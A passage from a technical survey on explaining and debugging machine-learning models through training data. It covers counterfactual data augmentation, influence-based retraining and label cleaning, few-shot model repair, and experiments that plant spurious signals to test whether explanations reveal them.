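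The concepts take part in the computation. Before the model chooses a word, it expresses its representation as a sum of 33,732 named concepts, about 101,000 unnamed ones and a remainder. The last step is linear, so each word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts. In the company's own tests, concepts accounted for more than 84% of the contributions, and the model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the average for models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

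Tracing to training data works quite differently, as Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains. The company divided the training corpus into about 11 billion short passages and used a separate, smaller model to turn each into a list of 1,024 numbers. To trace an answer, the system averages Steerling's representation over a stretch of text, which gives 4,096 numbers. Another small network converts these into the smaller model's 1,024-number format, and a search returns the closest passages. For an answer about putting all one's savings into a single stock, it returned passages about investment risk.

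In the technical report, Guide Labs writes that it seeks "similarity not causation" and does not claim to measure the influence of training data, a more modest position than in the two posts. The system also falls short of the report's standard that similarity scores should reflect the model's own representation, because the stored passages have only the smaller model's representation. In the company's test of the search, a passage from the index was among its own ten closest matches 96.8% of the time. This tests the search, but not the translation from Steerling's representation or whether a retrieved passage affected an answer.

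Someone who disputes one of Steerling's answers therefore can't use this list to find a flipping set. The model doesn't use the index when it generates an answer, so deleting a passage from the index would change the list of sources but not the answer. Guide Labs corrects outputs by suppressing concepts during generation, which leaves the training data unchanged. Guide Labs' public *Steerling* package does not directly support tracing outputs to training data.

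Another of the company's designs, PRISM, is closer to a wrapper box. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes models of 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters that compute each prediction from a small selection of learned prototypes, which are linked to training data. *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025) reports that these models stay within 5% of ordinary models on the company's own tests. Because the prototypes are learned, like the centres of clusters, knowing which ones produced a word doesn't by itself show which training texts would have to be removed for the model to choose a different word.

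## Film reviews: adding counterexamples and retraining

If most horror films in a collection have bad reviews, a model may learn to treat the word "horror" as a sign of dislike. As with the wolves in snow, every label may be correct, so the remedy is to add the favourable reviews of horror films that the data lack. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to produce such reviews by revising existing ones. An editor changes a review just enough to reverse its sentiment, and the model trains on both versions. Anything the editor left alone, such as the genre, then appears with both labels. Researchers call these revisions counterfactual because each is a guess at how the review would have read if its author had felt the opposite way.

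### How a revision weakens a genre word

Suppose the training data consist of two reviews, "a dull horror film" and "a gripping romance". The opinion feature is +1 for "gripping" and -1 for "dull", and the genre feature is +1 for "romance" and -1 for "horror". A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The targets are +1 for a positive review and -1 for a negative one, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit both reviews perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero weights gives each feature a weight of 0.5, because the two features always change together. The model then scores "a gripping horror film" at 0.5 - 0.5 = 0, which favors neither label.

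Now add a revision of each review:

| Review | Opinion | Genre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dull horror film (original) | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| A gripping romance (original) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| A gripping horror film (revised) | +1 | -1 | +1 |
| A dull romance (revised) | -1 | +1 | -1 |

Each genre now has one positive and one negative review. The only weights that fit all four reviews are 1 for the opinion and 0 for the genre.

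### The original experiment

Kaushik and colleagues took 2,500 reviews from the film site IMDb, half of them positive, and gave each to two online workers. They told the workers to reverse the sentiment, keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes and paid 65 cents. Workers swapped adjectives, added doubts, put praise in sarcastic quotation marks or changed a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Two workers with the same review usually made different changes, and the places they edited overlapped by only about a quarter.

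The researchers used 1,707 of the reviews and their revisions for training, and 488 of each for testing. These are the accuracies of a support vector machine that counts words, and of BERT:

| Training reviews | Word counts: original test | Word counts: revised test | BERT: original test | BERT: revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
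| 1,700 original and their revisions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 revisions | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

When trained only on original reviews, the word-count model was only slightly more accurate than chance on the revised ones, and increasing the number of original reviews to 19,000 barely helped. Training on both versions largely fixed this, but lowered accuracy on original reviews by one or two percentage points. BERT had a much smaller problem before the revised reviews were added, perhaps because it had already been trained on so much other text. In the word-count model, "horror" and "romantic" had been among the strongest predictors of sentiment, and training on the combined data removed that link.

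Training on the mixture also seemed to help BERT with other kinds of text. Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, it raised accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets.

### Does the original have to be there?

Schmaltz tested whether the gain depends on having both versions of the same review. He kept the revisions but replaced their originals with unrelated original reviews, so that the model never saw a matching pair. He used the same classifier as for grammar checking, with BERT's parameters fixed:

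| Training reviews | Original test | Revised test | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 92.8% | 88.7% | 77.8% |
| 1,700 original and their revisions | 90.6% | 96.5% | 64.2% |
| 1,700 original and revisions of other reviews | 89.5% | 95.7% | 75.1% |
| 19,000 original | 93.0% | 87.9% | 72.0% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 revisions | 93.0% | 94.3% | 66.9% |
| 17,300 original and 1,700 revisions of other reviews | 93.0% | 90.2% | 76.5% |

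In the smaller data set, unpaired revisions produced 7.0 of the 7.8 points gained on revised reviews. The remaining 0.8 points equal about four of the 488 reviews. In the larger data set, unpaired revisions produced only 2.3 of the 6.4 points gained, so pairing accounted for most of the gain there.

Schmaltz concludes that much of the improvement comes from the particular language of the revised reviews, which appears in both the training and test data. The control alone can't establish this, because favourable revisions of other horror reviews also weaken the link between horror and dislike. In the four-review example, replacing the originals with different reviews that have the same pattern would give the same weights. Original, unedited reviews are a fairer test, and on these, adding revisions to the training data made the model slightly worse or left it unchanged.

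The results on tweets contradict the earlier ones. Adding paired revisions to the smaller data set lowered accuracy by more than 13 points. With a smaller version of BERT that ignores capital letters, paired revisions lowered accuracy by 2 points with the smaller data set and raised it by 4 with the larger one. Unpaired revisions did better than paired ones in all four comparisons. Schmaltz suspects that pairs make the model focus on the exact words editors inserted and deleted, few of which appear in the same form in tweets. Kaushik and colleagues had retrained all of BERT's parameters, which may explain part of the disagreement.

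Pairing did have one of its intended effects. Schmaltz checked whether the words his classifier marked as positive were those that editors had changed. On original reviews, the F0.5 score was 10.5 after training on originals alone, 15.8 with unpaired revisions and 20.1 with pairs. But when he used 245 reviews with word-level labels to adjust the cut-off, paired and unpaired revisions both reached 32.4. He suggests that people could instead mark the relevant words in an exemplar database, which would probably cost less than rewriting whole reviews.

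### Clues that editors leave behind

Schmaltz also trained a classifier to tell revised reviews from original ones. It was right 79.6% of the time overall and 84.0% of the time on negative reviews. The word "bad" was about equally common in both kinds of review, but the classifier treated it as a sign of revision because editors used it differently. Some revisions are odd English, such as "Highly, hugely not recommended!" or "One of the bad classic comedies". Using better editors did not solve the problem, as the same classifier recognised 76.8% of revisions by language researchers, one of whom had changed "instant classic" to "instant film".

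Revisions that weaken one spurious correlation can strengthen another if editors keep making the same edit to produce the same label. A recognisable style is harmless by itself, because half of the revisions are positive, so knowing that someone revised a review doesn't help predict its sentiment. But suppose "not" appears in 50 negative and 40 positive reviews, and editors then create 30 more negative ones by inserting "not" into praise. The share of reviews with "not" that are negative rises from 56% to 67%, and a model that learns this link may misread "not bad at all".

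A similar result came from a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared training on 8,300 sentence pairs, most of them revisions, with training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Models trained on the mostly revised set did no better on text from other sources. That set was also less varied, with about 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200. When the researchers added the harmless phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence, models trained with revisions did worse than models trained on only the 1,700 pairs the editors had started from.

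Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found the likely cause. In the ordinary data, "contradiction" was already the most common label when the second sentence contained a negation, and the revisions made it even more common. On the same test, accuracy was 57.5% with ordinary data and 49.6% with revised data.

Editors can also teach a model to ignore something that matters. Suppose the two film reviews had read "a dull, badly acted horror film" and "a gripping, well acted romance", and editors changed only "dull" and "gripping". Good and bad acting, like the two genres, would then each appear with both labels, so the weight on acting would fall to zero. Before the revisions, each of the three features had a weight of one-third, so the score for "a badly acted horror film" would go from -0.67 to 0. Joshi and He proved for a linear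 model that this loss can outweigh the benefit when editors change too few of the features that matter.

The same weakness appeared in practice. A model trained on pairs in which editors had only inserted words was right on 79.3% of new pairs of that kind, while a model trained on ordinary data was right on 74.9%. On pairs that differed by a negation, the first model scored 55.0% and the ordinary model 69.3%. Training on more kinds of edit helped, even with the same number of examples. Overall, the revised data worked better than ordinary data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples.

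Larger edits may avoid some of these problems. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues had a language model rewrite film reviews more freely. In some settings, classifiers trained on these rewrites did better than those trained on careful human revisions. But machine-written revisions vary in quality. In *Macro* (2026), one method of generating them improved accuracy on two classification tasks, while another lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that revisions made models less robust on English sentence pairs but more robust on Arabic, Hindi and Swahili ones.

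The clearest gains still come on tests made of revised examples. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) concerns opinions about particular features of a product or service. Its best method raised accuracy on revised test pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%, but on the standard test only from 87.2% to 88.4%. Few researchers have fine-tuned large language models on counterfactual data, according to *COFFEQA* (2026), so there is less evidence about those models.

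### Choosing what to add

The workers in Kaushik and colleagues' study revised reviews without knowing which ones the model got wrong, or why. An example-based explanation could guide their revisions. In *Pair the Dots*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020) first find the input word the prediction is most sensitive to. They then use influence functions to estimate which training examples made the model so sensitive to that word, and blank out words in those examples to see which words matter.

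One test review said the "best way" to have any hope of enjoying a film was to lower one's expectations. The model relied on "best" and classified the review as positive. The training examples behind this prediction included "in fact, the best in recent memory" and "another best of the year selection". This explanation identifies both a feature and a set of training examples behind the error, though it is only an estimate. It suggests adding training reviews in which "best" isn't praise.

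In *HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), the user chooses among examples already in the training data. The model tended to predict that one sentence follows from another whenever the two share enough words. For instance, it would label "the judge thanked the lawyer" as following from "the lawyer thanked the judge". The user picks a few sentence pairs that invite this mistake, and the system retrieves the training examples that it estimates would most improve the model's answers to them. The user rates from 1 to 5 how similar each example is to the chosen pair, where "similar" means involving the same shortcut. For each point of the rating, the system creates ten altered copies of the example, using synonyms or translating the text into another language and back, and then fine-tunes the model on these copies.

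This builds on *FastIF* (2020), a faster way to estimate influence, whose developers improved a similar model's accuracy by 2.5% by fine-tuning it directly on influential examples. Zylberajch and colleagues compared versions of the procedure with five chosen pairs and 20 training examples for each. The table gives accuracy on sentences that share their words:

| Procedure | Second sentence follows | Second sentence doesn't follow |
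|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Random pairs, influential examples only | 99.1% | 1.1% |
| Random pairs, user ratings and altered copies | 98.1% | 2.1% |
| Hand-picked pairs, altered copies without ratings | 99.3% | 3.8% |
| Hand-picked pairs, user ratings and altered copies | 92.7% | 20.8% |

The ratings helped only when the user had also picked the pairs. Extra data doesn't explain their benefit, because without ratings every example got the maximum of 50 copies. The model also did more than switch its answers to "doesn't follow", since it gained 20 points on one kind of sentence and lost 7 on the other. But it still failed on four-fifths of the difficult cases, and the experiment had only one user, an expert.

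CINCER, which lets a person correct labels, deals with a different fault. Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, designed it for data that arrive one example at a time. The system is suspicious of a new example if the model gives its own prediction a probability more than 0.2 higher than that of the label supplied. It then looks for the training example whose removal would most increase the model's belief in the supplied label, searching only among examples that carry the label the model predicted. With z for the new example and zₖ for a training example, it chooses the k that maximises

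$$-\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top F^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_k,\hat\theta)$$

This is the influence formula with a matrix F in place of the Hessian. F approximates the Hessian but has no negative curvature, and the researchers calculate it only for the network's last layer. In their tests, they found more mislabelled examples with F than with the usual approximation of the Hessian.

If an image of a 7 arrives with the label "1", CINCER might show a correctly labelled 7 beside it, and the person would correct the new label. If the new label is right, the older example that led CINCER to question it is probably the one that needs correcting. Teso and colleagues gave a random 20% of the training examples wrong labels. CINCER corrected 33% to 80% more of these labels than methods that questioned only the new example. Relabelling the old examples also produced better models than deleting them. But random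 errors are an easy case, and Teso and colleagues say that systematic errors may require checking whole groups of examples together.

Neither CINCER nor HILDIF would be enough for the horror reviews. The reviews' labels are correct, so there are none for CINCER to fix. HILDIF can multiply favourable reviews of horror films only if the collection already contains some. Otherwise someone has to find or write them.

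### Repairing a model with ten examples

A small number of new examples may be enough if the fault is narrow. Malon, Li and Kruus (2022), in *Fast Few-shot Debugging for NLU Test Suites*, took BERT models that failed on particular kinds of sentence and gave them ten correct examples of each kind. Fine-tuning on ten examples takes seconds, but it can damage the rest of what the model has learned. Their method therefore has three steps:

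1. Fine-tune the model on the ten examples until it gets them all right.
2. Search the original training data for 20 examples that the model used to get right and now gets wrong.
3. Go back to the original model and fine-tune it on all 30.

The table averages the results for five kinds of sentence pair on which the model had almost always failed. The times are for one of the five:

| Method | Accuracy on the fault | Accuracy on the ordinary test | Time |
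|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.3% | 83.8% | |
| Ten examples only | 98.6% | 81.2% | 11 seconds |
| Ten examples and 20 newly broken ones | 97.2% | 83.7% | 25 seconds |
| Full retraining with the ten mixed in | 40.3% | 83.5% | 3.5 hours |
| Full retraining, half of each batch from the ten | 95.6% | 83.6% | about 7 hours |

Using the newly broken examples prevented almost all of the damage. Simply mixing ten examples into a training set of about 393,000 had much less effect on the fault. The method was less reliable for sentiment. In one group of tests, it raised accuracy on the fault from 61.6% to 77.7% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.5% to 88.5%.

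The high scores on the fault are partly due to how the tests were built. Their sentences come from templates, which Malon and colleagues acknowledge makes them easier to learn. In all five groups, the right answer is also always that the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. A model could therefore pass by learning a new shortcut, that sentences of this form never follow. The ordinary test would hardly detect this shortcut if such sentences are rare there.

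*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) defines a successful edit as one that changes the model's answers to related inputs, including rephrasings and logical consequences, but not to unrelated ones. The related inputs make up the edit's scope. Measuring side effects properly requires testing inputs just outside this scope, where an edit is most likely to change answers it shouldn't.

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024) sets a stricter test of whether a correction carries over to other text. For each behaviour, the model gets one simple example to learn from, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", or to avoid, such as a sentence that calls researchers coldhearted. The test cases are all more complex, such as a paragraph that calls for the capital's name, and the new model may differ from the old one only within a strict limit.

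Under these conditions the gains are small. The best method used a Backpack, a language model that stores several vectors for each word, one for each of its uses. It chooses the next word by adding these vectors up with different weights. Fine-tuning about ten of the vectors per example improved results by 4.8%, compared with 0.3% for other kinds of fine-tuning. The researchers also applied the changes learned by a small Backpack to the outputs of GPT-J, a model 35 times larger. In one setting, this improved GPT-J's results by 4.1%, compared with 1.0% from editing GPT-J itself.

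## Planted spurious signals: do training examples reveal them?

Adding favourable reviews of horror films helps only if someone already suspects that the model has linked horror with dislike. Researchers test whether training examples can reveal such a link by planting one. They add a meaningless signal to some of the training data, check that the model has learned to rely on it, and see whether people could discover that reliance from an explanation.

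### The argument from unnamed features

Suppose a hospital treats many patients with pneumonia and prints its own mark in the corner of every X-ray. A model trained on X-rays from several hospitals may learn to predict pneumonia from the mark. As with the five wolves in snow, a doctor who sees five marked X-rays with cloudy lungs may well conclude that the model recognises cloudy lungs, even if all five really determined the prediction. So an explanation can mislead even when it is accurate:

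1. A training example has many features.
2. The explanation identifies the example but not the feature that mattered.
3. Readers assume that it was a feature that makes sense to them.
4. A model that relies on a spurious correlation can therefore appear to reason well.

The first premise is hard to dispute for X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a network correctly identified the hospital system behind 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from one source. The labels that mark the left or right side of the body were especially influential, but the network didn't need them. In a sample of 100 X-rays, each divided into 49 regions, about 36 regions per image, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that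 models can also predict a patient's sex from medical images in which people can't see it.

The second premise holds for any method that only scores whole examples. Suppose a network represents each X-ray by two numbers, one for the lungs and one for the mark. There are two training examples, a marked X-ray with pneumonia (target +1) and an unmarked healthy one (target -1). The last step of the network is a linear model, trained from zero weights like the one for the film reviews. The table compares a network in which the mark stands out with one in which the lungs do:

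| | Mark stands out | Lungs stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, with mark (lungs, mark) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Healthy, without mark (lungs, mark) | (-1, -3) | (-3, -1) |
| Learned weights (lungs, mark) | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.1) |
| Output for a new X-ray identical to the first | 1 | 1 |
| Amount from each training example | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Amount from the mark | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Output for healthy lungs with the mark | +0.8 | -0.8 |

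The two networks give the same output, and each training example contributes the same amount in both. But one network relies mainly on the mark and would diagnose pneumonia in a healthy patient from this hospital. A reader couldn't tell the networks apart by ranking the examples. The premise isn't true of every method, since a second formula did point to a feature in the hospital readmission case.

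The third premise is about people and is the least certain. A doctor might notice the same mark on five X-rays, especially if the lungs looked different in each. A slight blur would be easier to miss. Some readers may find the examples baffling and not think of any feature.

### Planting a signal and checking that it worked

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They ask whether explanations would help her discover this.

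The experiments used three collections of images: hand X-rays, which the models sorted into five stages of development; knee X-rays, which the models graded for arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. One class in each collection carried an added signal: a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag "MGH" appeared on the images of children before puberty. Unlike the tag and stripes, the blur is not easy to see.

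Adding a signal doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore took images without the signal that the model had not assigned to the chosen class j, added the signal, and counted how often the model switched to j:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x + \text{signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. They acknowledge that a normal model might still rely on some other spurious correlation.

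Without this check, we can't rule out that an explanation that fails to show the signal is correct. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) recommend a similar check, comparing the model's accuracy on the original data with that of a model trained without the planted fault.

### What the ranked training examples revealed

Adebayo and colleagues ranked training images by influence. Because influence estimates for deep networks are unreliable, they calculated influence for a simpler linear model trained to imitate each network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87, so the rankings describe a close imitation of each network rather than the network itself.

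They scored each ranking by the share of top-ranked training images that had the same class as the test image. This is a common check on example-based explanations, since people expect a picture of a beagle to be explained by other beagles. They then compared different models' scores with a statistical test.

When the researchers knew the signal and looked for it, they found that images with the signal made up a larger share of the top ranks in spurious models than in normal ones. But the share of images from the right class also rose. For a hand X-ray from before puberty, a normal model's top ten might contain seven images from that class and three from the next stage, whose bones look similar. A model that relies on the tag might return ten tagged images, all from the right class. The spurious model looks better by this score, which Adebayo and colleagues warn can create "illusory confidence".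 This directly supports the argument's conclusion, at least where the reader judges an explanation by its labels.

Even someone who noticed the tag on all ten images could not be sure that the model used it. If every training image of this class has the tag, a model that used only the bones would also return tagged images.

To imitate a user who doesn't know about the signal, the researchers compared normal and spurious models on images without it. The test found no difference between the models' scores on these images or on images with the signal. The second result is hard to reconcile with the reported rise in class matches. The published table shows only whether the test found a difference, and failing to find one doesn't prove the rankings were the same.

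The longer version of the paper, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), describes the practical problem. To discover that a model relies on a hospital tag, a person has to choose a test image with a tag and then notice that the top training images have tags too, which they would know to do only if they already suspected the tag.

They also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some of them that the model might rely on spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

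| What participants saw | Told about signals? | Normal model | Spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | No | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | No | 4 | 4 |
| Predictions only | Yes | 3 | 4 |

People who saw training examples were less willing to recommend the spurious model than people who saw only predictions, but when nobody had warned them about spurious signals, they were also less willing to recommend the normal model. The examples seem to have made them more cautious in general without helping them tell the models apart. This doesn't fit the third premise very well, since participants who found the examples sensible should have trusted the spurious model more.

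### Heat maps and concepts in the same experiments

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't use training examples in this way. One kind, heat maps, highlights the input pixels that mattered most. On hand X-rays with the tag, the maps for spurious models were fairly similar to an ideal map of the tag, scoring 0.65 to 0.81. For the blur, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. The maps also produced false alarms, still scoring 0.46 to 0.61 on the tag for normal models, which ignored it.

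Concept activation measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user illustrates with a set of images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. Scores for other concepts did not reveal the signals. In the study with 200 people, concept activation was the only method that led participants to reject a spurious model, with a median rating of 2, and only after the researchers had told them about possible signals.

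### Information that people may not notice

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, challenged the finding that explanations reveal nothing about unknown signals. They replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could identify which explanations from the remaining models came from those that relied on the signal. Random guessing would be right half the time.

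The models sorted computer-generated shapes from two collections, dSprites and 3dshapes. The signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise. For explanations that consisted of influential examples, found with a version of TracIn, the classifier's accuracy was:

| Signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unmarked images of other classes | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unmarked images of other classes |
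|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 89% | 86% | 68% | 62% |
| Stripe | 88% | 83% | 87% | 84% |
| Noise | 80% | 71% | 70% | 65% |

Most surprisingly, the columns for unmarked images show some evidence of the fault in the influential examples, even though these test images neither had the signal nor belonged to the class associated with it. The score that Adebayo and colleagues used counts only class labels, so it could easily miss such evidence.

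But the classifier had a large advantage over the engineer with the arthritis model. It was trained on explanations from 140 models, half of which were known to rely on the signal, while she has only one model. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that the information is often imperceptible to people and that researchers should look for ways to extract it.

### Shared words in language inference

Influential training examples have helped expose a shortcut in a language model. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) trained BERT on 10,000 sentence pairs to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. They tested it on HANS, which other researchers had designed to expose the same shared-words shortcut as in the HILDIF experiment. In each HANS pair, the second sentence uses only words from the first.

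In one pair, the first sentence was passive and the second active, but both meant that the secretary had encouraged the manager. The model correctly answered that the second follows from the first. The most supportive training examples included a sentence paired with an exact copy of itself, and "Inverse price caps" paired with "Inward caps on price". Neither example involves the passive, but both pair texts that share words, so the model may have relied on word overlap rather than an understanding of the passive.

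To measure this pattern, Han and colleagues compared each training example's influence score s with the share o of words that its two sentences had in common, and fitted a curve:

$$o \approx a s^2 + b s + c$$

If the model relies on shared words, examples that strongly support the prediction and examples that strongly oppose it should both have many of them. The curve then bends upwards at both ends, and a is positive. For an irrelevant feature, a should be about zero. The average values, in thousandths, were:

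| Test pairs | a for shared words |
|---|---|
| HANS, model answered "follows" | 3.28 |
| HANS, model answered "doesn't follow" | 3.30 |
| Ordinary pairs | 0.65 |
| HANS, second sentence really follows | 3.05 |
| The same pairs, with "not" added to the second sentence | 0.53 |

The low value for ordinary pairs suggests that the model relied less on shared words outside HANS. When the researchers added "not", the value for shared words fell and the value for negation rose from -1.13 to 0.27, as if negation had partly replaced shared words as the model's shortcut.

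The first two rows are harder to interpret because the value is the same whether or not the model gave the answer that the shortcut would produce. Han and colleagues take this to mean that the model recognised the shared words in both cases, but the value can't be used to identify which predictions the shortcut determined.

Han and colleagues also checked the influence scores by retraining the model. Removing the most supportive tenth of the training examples lowered the model's confidence in its predictions by 11.6% on average, while removing a random tenth had almost no effect. This confirms that the examples mattered, but not that their shared words did. The researchers note that finding a feature in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it.

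### Highlighting parts of training examples

Training feature attribution is meant to avoid relying on the second premise by identifying which parts of a training example made the example influential. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues developed it for text in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), and Bacha and George extended it to images.

Bacha and George score a training image by the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the test image's gradient. The score is 1 if training on either image would push the parameters in the same direction. They then calculate how the score changes with each pixel of the training image x:

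$$S(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z),\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})\big), \qquad \text{map} = \nabla_x S(z, z_{\text{test}})$$

For a linear model, each example's contribution can be divided exactly among its features. In the table of two networks, each 0.5 splits into 0.05 for the lungs and 0.45 for the mark in the network where the mark stands out. In the network where the lungs stand out, the lungs get 0.45 and the mark gets 0.05. This distinguishes the two networks, which looked identical before the split.

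In one experiment, Bacha and George trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training images of sheep. The network then mistook many sheep without the square for cows. An ordinary heat map of one of these test images highlighted the sheep, since the image had no square to highlight. The most influential training image was a sheep with the square, and the new map highlighted the square. The map, rather than the choice of image, is evidence that the square mattered, because every training image of a sheep had one.

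Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested their version on film reviews that contain a numerical rating, such as "8/10". Classifiers tend to use the rating instead of the reviewer's words. The researchers listed the five most important words for each test prediction. A rating appeared in 64% to 78% of the lists based on the test review alone, and in up to 99% of those based on parts of training reviews, though results varied greatly between versions. When every word of an influential review counted equally, a rating never appeared.

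They also planted new signals in film reviews, such as particular first names in positive ones, and asked nine graduate students to find them. The students saw reviews that the model had misclassified and could try out their own sentences on it. They knew that they were looking for words linked to a label:

| Explanation | Signal correctly identified | Average number of sentences tried |
|---|---|---|
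| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 |
| Important words in the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 |
| Important words in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 |

Most students who saw only whole training reviews gave up early. They mostly failed to find any feature, rather than settling on a sensible but wrong one. The study is very small. The students with the best explanations also ran the most tests of their own, so the explanations may have helped mainly by suggesting what to try.

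Whole examples can sometimes reveal an unexpected pattern. While examining a model's wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed that the influential training examples often had the same wording as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" When they changed the questions to "Is X different from Y?", every answer should have reversed, but only 23% did.

### What each method needs to know

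All of these methods depend on some knowledge about the fault, but they need different things:

| Method | What the user needs beforehand |
|---|---|
| Ranked training examples, as Adebayo and colleagues tested them | A test input that contains the signal |
| The curve that Han and colleagues fitted | A suspected feature that can be measured in every training example, and test inputs that contain it |
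| Parts of training texts, from Pezeshkpour and colleagues | A set of test texts on which the shortcut affects the answer |
| Parts of training images, from Bacha and George | A test image on which the shortcut causes an error |
| The classifier that Cardozo and colleagues trained | Many models known to rely, or not to rely, on the signal |

Finding suitable test inputs can be difficult. Idahl and colleagues deleted every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from a collection of film reviews. A model trained on the rest was right on only 47.5% of the test sentences with that word, but these made up less than 3.3% of the test set. A person who checks 20 random test sentences has less than an even chance of seeing one with the word. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the choice of test inputs the biggest challenge for their approach. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) notes the same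 weakness in methods for reducing reliance on spurious correlations, which typically assume that someone has already identified the feature.

### Testing whether a feature is the cause

The most direct test of a suspected feature is to change only that feature in the input and run the model again. The spurious score does this by adding the signal. To test the hospital mark, one would erase it from some X-rays and paste it onto others. One should also cover a patch of the same size elsewhere, because any damage to an image might change the prediction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues included such a comparison in a study of offensive tweets, where masking the word "white" changed 33.3% of predictions and masking a random word changed 1.8%.

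It is harder to change one feature of a text without disturbing others, as the revised film reviews showed. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the process with language models. One model proposes features that might be linked to a label, and a statistical test keeps those that are. Another model rewrites texts to remove each feature without changing the right answer, and a third checks the result. In a sample of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the right answer.

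In tests of ten features of sentence pairs that were strongly linked to a label, BERT relied on nine, but RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text, relied on only six. One of the strongest links in the data, between "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, affected neither model. So even a strong correlation in the training data is not evidence that a particular model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava caution that a rewrite can't hold everything else fixed and often removes several suspected features together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one.

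Changing the input tests what the trained model relies on. Testing whether a feature of the training examples taught the model that reliance requires changing the feature in the training data and retraining. Deleting the influential examples is not enough, because deleting an X-ray removes the image of the lungs as well as the mark. It is better to compare models trained on the same X-rays with and without the mark, preferably from the same random initialization.

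Bacha and George tested this with photographs of dogs, ships and cars. They added a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs and trained a new network for each percentage. As the percentage rose, the networks mistook more ships with the patch for dogs, and the maps of influential training images increasingly highlighted the patch. Since the researchers changed only the patch, it must have caused the increase in errors.

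They also tested the maps by keeping only the highlighted pixels of a training image and replacing the rest with an average colour. One training step on this masked image usually helped the test prediction more than a step on an image that kept the same number of random pixels. When a fifth of the pixels were kept, the loss on the test image fell by 0.08 on average with highlighted pixels and rose by 0.08 with random ones. This supports the maps, though a single step is a much weaker test than retraining.

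Erasing the mark from a real X-ray might change nothing even if the model relies on the hospital, because most other regions of the image also identify the hospital. One could instead retrain the model on data in which every hospital has the same proportion of pneumonia patients. If the errors on healthy patients from the first hospital then disappeared, the link between hospital and disease would be the likely cause of those errors, although the experiment would not show which signs of the hospital the model had used.

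## User studies: what people conclude from the examples they are shown

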